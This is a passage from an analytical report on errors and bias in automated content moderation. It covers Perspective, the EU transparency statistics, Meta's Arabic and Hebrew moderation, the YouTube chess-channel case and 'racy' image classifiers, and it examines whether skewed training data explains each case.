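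Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for raters let them apply the label if only one of these conditions held. Raters could therefore have marked comments as toxic that did not meet the published definition. It is not known how often they did so or who they were. Outsiders can show that Perspective flags a dialect too often, but they cannot establish whether the cause was the choice of raters, the instructions or the selection of comments.

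After Perspective closes, researchers won't even be able to run new tests. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to study which words go with high scores. But they won't be able to change a word and see how the score changes, unless the archive already contains both versions of the sentence. Hartmann's team has asked Jigsaw to release the model versions, the instructions for raters and the remaining score distributions.

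Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Anyone can inspect those datasets, so Detoxify's errors are easier to trace, but explanations of them may not apply to Perspective.

### What European law makes companies publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official language. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms did not explain how they compiled their statistics, and that differences between reports made them hard to compare. A common template now includes accuracy, precision, recall and the method of calculation.

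The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight platforms:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
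| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, user content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 98% | 96% | 99.96% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be very high when harmful posts are rare, even if a model misses many of them. For example, if 1,000 of a million posts are harmful and a model catches 520 of them while wrongly flagging 22 others, its recall is 52% and its precision 96%, much like Facebook's, but its accuracy is 99.95%.

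Some of the figures are hard to interpret. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its systems miss 99.85% of harmful user content, so the company may have counted something different from the others. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of posts. For a given precision P and recall R, accuracy is lowest when the set contains no harmless posts that the model correctly left alone:

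lowest possible accuracy = 1 ÷ (1/P + 1/R − 1)

With Snapchat's precision and recall, this gives 90%, but the company reported 84%. It may have used different samples for the three figures or averaged them across countries.

The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what LinkedIn did. Even a complete breakdown by language would not show whether a platform makes more mistakes on one dialect or on posts about one group.

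Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the law does not define "accuracy". A platform could calculate it as the share of removals that users did not successfully appeal, and could then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. The three researchers, who work at Meta, propose a check based on records that platforms already hold:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × removals reversed on appeal

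Here ε is the share of reversals that did not correct a real mistake, for example because the platform restored a post as a gesture of goodwill. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals and has promised that no more than 3% will be wrong. It has broken its promise unless ε is more than 36%. But the law does not require platforms to set such a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the check cannot detect discrimination. If one group appeals less often than another, its wrongful removals are less likely to be counted.

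These figures do not show how a company chose or labelled its training posts. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues noted in their audit of the five services that this right does not cover outside moderation services such as Perspective.

The EU's AI Act deals with training data more directly, requiring developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary might name a forum or web collection that an investigator could examine. It does not have to include individual examples or their labels, so it would not show how many comments labeled toxic contained the word "gay" or who labeled them. The requirement would not normally cover a classifier built only for moderation, because it is not a general-purpose model.

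## Documented platform cases and how far each was traced

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far on data they could read and change. When a platform's own model makes the error, usually only the company can read and change the training data, and it chooses how much to publish. The table grades the best-known cases by how much of the chain from error to training data is public.

| Case | Is the error documented? | Is the feature known? | Did anyone examine the training data? | Did anyone test a repair? |
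|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta removes harmless Arabic posts | Yes, but with few usable rates | No, though dialect is a suspect | Not publicly | Meta made several changes but published no error rates |
| Meta misses hateful posts in Hebrew | Yes, without rates | Does not apply where no classifier was running | Meta reportedly said it had too little | Meta launched a classifier but published no results |
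| Instagram hides the hashtag #AlAqsa | Yes | Yes, the hashtag itself | Does not apply, because a person caused the error | Meta changed its procedure and reports no repeat |
| YouTube suspends a chess channel | Yes | No | No | No |
| Image classifiers rate women as "racy" | Partly, and Microsoft disputes it | In one test, a bra | No | No |
| Meta's newer AI removes harmless posts | Mainly by staff accounts | No | No | No |

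### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts, while groups that monitor antisemitism found hateful posts that stayed up. The Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned one from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

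BSR interviewed staff and users, read individual cases and looked at internal data. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and had apparently missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. Meta also made errors in the other direction, removing some Israelis' harmless posts and leaving up some praise of Hamas.

The review gives no error rates. BSR explained that the internal data were not good enough to publish and that nobody knew how common rule-breaking posts were in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Comparing removals per user can't show which language the models judged less accurately, because people who write more posts about banned organisations have more of them removed even at the same error rate.

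Access Now, a digital rights group, treated BSR's findings as proof that Meta's censorship of Palestinian content is "fundamentally biased". BSR itself concluded more narrowly that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently, and it found no sign of deliberate bias. Meta (2022) replied that publishing a response did not mean accepting the findings.

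### Which causes concern data and which concern policy

BSR named several possible causes, most of which have nothing to do with training data:

| Suspected cause | Type | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers misread Palestinian Arabic, and classifiers learned from their decisions | Label skew | Began sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect |
| Palestinian Arabic is less common than other dialects | Selection skew | Promised to take dialects into account where possible |
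| Meta had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew | Missing model | Launched one |
| The rule on dangerous organisations banned praise of Hamas even for its work as Gaza's government | Policy | Narrowed the rule and allowed more political discussion |
| Cases rose up to tenfold, with too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers | Staffing | Promised regular reviews of staffing |
| A contractor put #AlAqsa on a block list | Human error | Required approval by its own experts |

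The two causes that concern training data are also among the least certain. BSR lists higher error rates on Palestinian Arabic as a possibility for Meta to investigate, but elsewhere in the review it calls lower accuracy likely, partly because the training data "likely reproduces the errors of human reviewers". This is plausible, since raters' misreadings probably skewed the labels for African American English too. But BSR didn't publish an error rate for the dialect or a check of the labels. Meta could have asked speakers of Palestinian Arabic to relabel a random sample of training posts in their dialect, compared their corrections with those for another dialect, and retrained the classifier on the new labels.

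Instagram hid #AlAqsa from search results because a contractor had copied terms into its blocklist from a US Treasury list that included a group called the Al Aqsa Brigade. Al-Aqsa is also a mosque in Jerusalem and one of Islam's holiest sites, so an outsider could easily have concluded that a model associated the mosque with terrorism. Meta (2023) said that it knew of no comparable error since its own experts began approving additions to the blocklist.

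Even a perfect dataset would not remove the policy causes. BSR added that US terrorism designations, which shape Meta's rule, focus disproportionately on organisations that identify as Muslim. The rule also carries heavy penalties, so a wrongful removal could reduce the visibility of a journalist's later posts.

### Repairs without published error rates

Meta's main fix for Arabic was software that recognises a post's dialect and sends the post to a suitable reviewer. After reviewing two years of data, Meta concluded that this would make moderation of the most serious content more precise. BSR had instead suggested considering a classifier built for a particular dialect.

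The sorting began in November 2024. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) expects the sorting to reduce errors, but it gives no error rate from before or after the change. Sorting could also improve the training data if classifiers learn from the new reviewers' decisions. Older labels would still contain mistakes unless somebody corrected them, and the update does not mention relabelling.

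A fall in wrongful removals would also be hard to attribute to the sorting of Arabic posts alone, because Meta had already loosened its rules. It had replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and had allowed more discussion of subjects such as elections and peace agreements (Meta, 2024). Meta could have separated the effects by first introducing the sorting for a random share of Arabic posts and comparing their error rate with that of the rest.

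By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It dropped work on measuring how much hate speech targets each protected group, citing limited resources. Those figures could help show which attacks its models miss. In late 2024, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* called Meta's response to BSR insufficient and said that Meta still moderated content about Palestine too heavily while inflammatory Hebrew posts spread.

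How Meta measures accuracy is also disputed. L'Orient Today's *The Guardian: Meta's disparity in moderating Hebrew vs. Arabic content* (2024) relays a claim that Meta did not evaluate the two languages by the same process. Meta told BSR that it had a "robust accuracy program" that covered Arabic. Even if both statements are true, accuracy in the two languages cannot be compared fairly if it was measured in different ways.

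### The Hebrew classifier that lacked data

When Meta announced its Hebrew classifier in 2022, it warned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because training them takes large amounts of text. It marked work on the classifier complete in September 2023. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported that Meta's tools sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively.

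Shtaya (2023) reports in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* that Meta had admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. This more specific account is compatible with the other one, since Meta could have launched a classifier and still considered it unfit for those comments.

Meta itself reportedly named its data as the problem. It had judged that it had too little data to use the classifier at all, so nothing was scoring the missed comments for hostile speech in Hebrew. The misses therefore did not come from a model that had learned a false association. Neither report gives the number of Hebrew examples Meta had or the classifier's test results.

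### A lower threshold for Palestinian comments

Meta also lowered the confidence it needed to act on a comment that month, from 80% to 40% across the region and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Meta said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it had to lower the threshold further there to get the results it saw elsewhere.

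If the scores were accurate probabilities, 60% to 75% of the comments scored between 25% and 40% were harmless. Meta acted on those comments if they came from the Palestinian territories but not if they came from Israel or Lebanon. Better training data would not remove that difference.

Meta's explanation does not rule out a fault in the model. A larger number of hateful comments would not by itself change what a score of 30% means. But if the classifier scored hateful comments in Palestinian Arabic too low, many of them would have fallen below the 40% threshold. Skewed training data could have caused this. Meta could check whether the scores were too low by comparing them with the judgements of people who speak the dialect.

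### The leaked 77%

In 2021 the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of internal documents, one of which contained a figure that critics still quote. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, says that moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, attribute the errors to algorithms rather than moderators.

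If human moderators made the mistakes and classifiers then trained on their decisions, skewed labels would be a likely cause. If a classifier made the mistakes, the cause could equally be how posts were selected or where the threshold was set.

The 77% figure is probably the share of Arabic posts flagged as terrorist content that were harmless, not the share of all harmless Arabic posts that Facebook flagged. If so, it is still a serious failure for a counterterrorism system, because most of the people it acts against have done nothing wrong.

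Facebook also found that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure doesn't apply to all removals. The Associated Press adds that most of the moderators were Moroccan, struggled with Arabic's 30 or so dialects and sometimes relied on Google Translate. Facebook replied it had hired more staff who knew local dialects and admitted, "We still have more work to do."

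This evidence supports BSR's suspicion about reviewers' mistakes, but it does not show how many of those mistakes entered a training set. The figures are also too old to describe Meta's current systems.

### Government requests as a source of labels

A more recent allegation does concern training data. The Palestine Chronicle's *Crackdown on Pro-Palestinian Content* quotes Drop Site News's unnamed insiders as saying that Meta was training a moderation AI that would base future decisions on removals made at Israel's request. Drop Site put Meta's rate of compliance with these requests at 94% since 7 October 2023. Israel's State Attorney's Office reported that platforms had complied with 92% of its takedown requests in 2023, a figure The Intercept (2026) applies to Meta.

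If the insiders are right, selection skew is likely, because one government chose the posts. There would also be label skew if reviewers approved requests to remove posts that broke no rule. The high compliance rate does not measure how often that happened, since most of the requests may have concerned real violations. The share of the training set that these posts would make up is also unknown. Meta said in 2025 that it was still building the systems to count posts removed under its own rules at governments' request.

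### The chess channel

On 28 June 2020, YouTube suspended Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube called the content "harmful and dangerous" without further explanation and restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić guessed that the phrase "black against white" had triggered the suspension.

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether such a mistake was plausible. They ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One had learned from the tweets labelled by Davidson's earlier team and the other from posts on the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The researchers then read 100 of the comments that each classifier had flagged:

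| Result | Trained on tweets | Trained on Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Hateful, out of 100 flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless, out of 100 flagged | 87 | 82 |
| Unclear, out of 100 flagged | 8 | 3 |

In a larger sample of 1,000 flagged comments, 82.4% were harmless, including one that began, "White's attack on Black is brutal." Like the leaked Arabic figure, this percentage is a share of flagged comments. If nearly all chess comments are harmless, the false positive rates were only about 1.1% and 0.35%.

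Across all the comments, each classifier would have caught an estimated 430 hateful ones, but the first would have wrongly flagged about 7,400 harmless comments and the second about 2,400. These estimates are rough because they are based on so few hateful comments. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that the Stormfront classifier's training data may have included hatred of Black people in a wider range of contexts. The classifiers also differ in design, so the training data may not be why their results differ.

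The researchers suspected that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" caused the false positives, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to replace "black" and "white" with "red" and "blue" in the flagged comments. Both training sets are public, so a team could then add harmless chess comments, retrain and count the false positives again.

None of this would explain the suspension itself. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh tested other people's classifiers on written comments, whereas YouTube suspended a video channel. A user's report or a reviewer's mistake could also have led to the suspension.

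### Photos of women rated as "racy"

Image classifiers can score photos for how sexually suggestive, or "racy", they are. Pulitzer Center's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), an investigation for the Guardian, describes two journalists' tests of tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photos. The tools tended to rate pictures of women as racier than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's tool gave two women in underwear a score of 96% and two men in underwear a score of 14%.

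One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then looked for the feature responsible by photographing himself. His photo in long trousers and no shirt scored below 22% on Microsoft's tool. Wearing a bra raised the score to 97%, and holding the bra beside him raised it to 99%. The test works much like swapping a word in a sentence, and the results suggest that the tool reacted more to the garment than to a woman's body. The garment can't explain every result, since Google's tool also rated a photo of a pregnant belly as very likely to be racy.

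Whether some of the apparent errors are real depends on what the label means. All three tools reacted strongly to a US National Cancer Institute photo demonstrating a breast examination. Microsoft's tool rated the image "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, which is clearly wrong. Amazon's label, "explicit nudity", may be literally correct if the photo showed a bare breast. Whether a site should hide the photo is a separate decision, and Amazon replied that its tool only returns labels for people to evaluate.

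Microsoft disputed the finding of bias, saying its initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The company gave no figures, and the investigation reported individual scores rather than error rates for a representative set of photos, so the disagreement is unresolved. Google said it was continuing to improve its classifiers.

The journalists also posted the two underwear photos on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the photo of women got eight views and the photo of men got 655. This is consistent with LinkedIn suppressing photos with high scores, but two posts are too few to rule out other reasons. LinkedIn said it combines automated techniques, human review and user reports.

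Margaret Mitchell, a former co-head of Google's ethical AI research group, suspected label skew. She thought straight men had probably labelled the training photos and might associate a man exercising with fitness but consider a woman exercising racy. Selection skew could produce the same scores. If most training photos with bras came from adult sites, a classifier could learn to treat a bra as sexual even if the labels were accurate. The companies did not disclose the training photos or who labelled them, so the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

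### Meta's newer AI systems

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content review in the next few years. Meta said that in early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said that they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and could adapt to regional slang and code words. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to handle over 90% of the review of some formats by the end of the year.

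Meta employees criticised these systems in the Guardian on 25 November. According to Harrison Dupré, they also complained that some moderation teams had shrunk by about half and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. It also denied enforcing its rules according to political affiliation.

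The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Arabic, while AI makes 700 in English and 170 in Arabic on the same posts. The total falls from 1,000 to 870, or 13%, but mistakes in Arabic rise by 70%. Meta has not said how its actual figure breaks down by language.

The critics' numbers have gaps too. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the count could have risen because more people reported takedowns to the group, and it does not show how many were mistakes or whether AI made them.

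The employees' accounts of wrongful removals and the test results Meta describes don't show what the newer systems learned from. A system that misreads an Arabic post might have learned the mistake in pretraining or from past reviewers' decisions, or it might be correctly applying a badly worded rule. Meta's tests would miss the mistake if their reference judgements contained the same misreading.

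The shift to AI also affects Meta's earlier fix of sorting Arabic posts by dialect, which helps because reviewers who know the dialect then read them. As AI takes over more of the reviewing, these reviewers will see fewer posts, and Meta will have fewer of their decisions to train or check the new systems.
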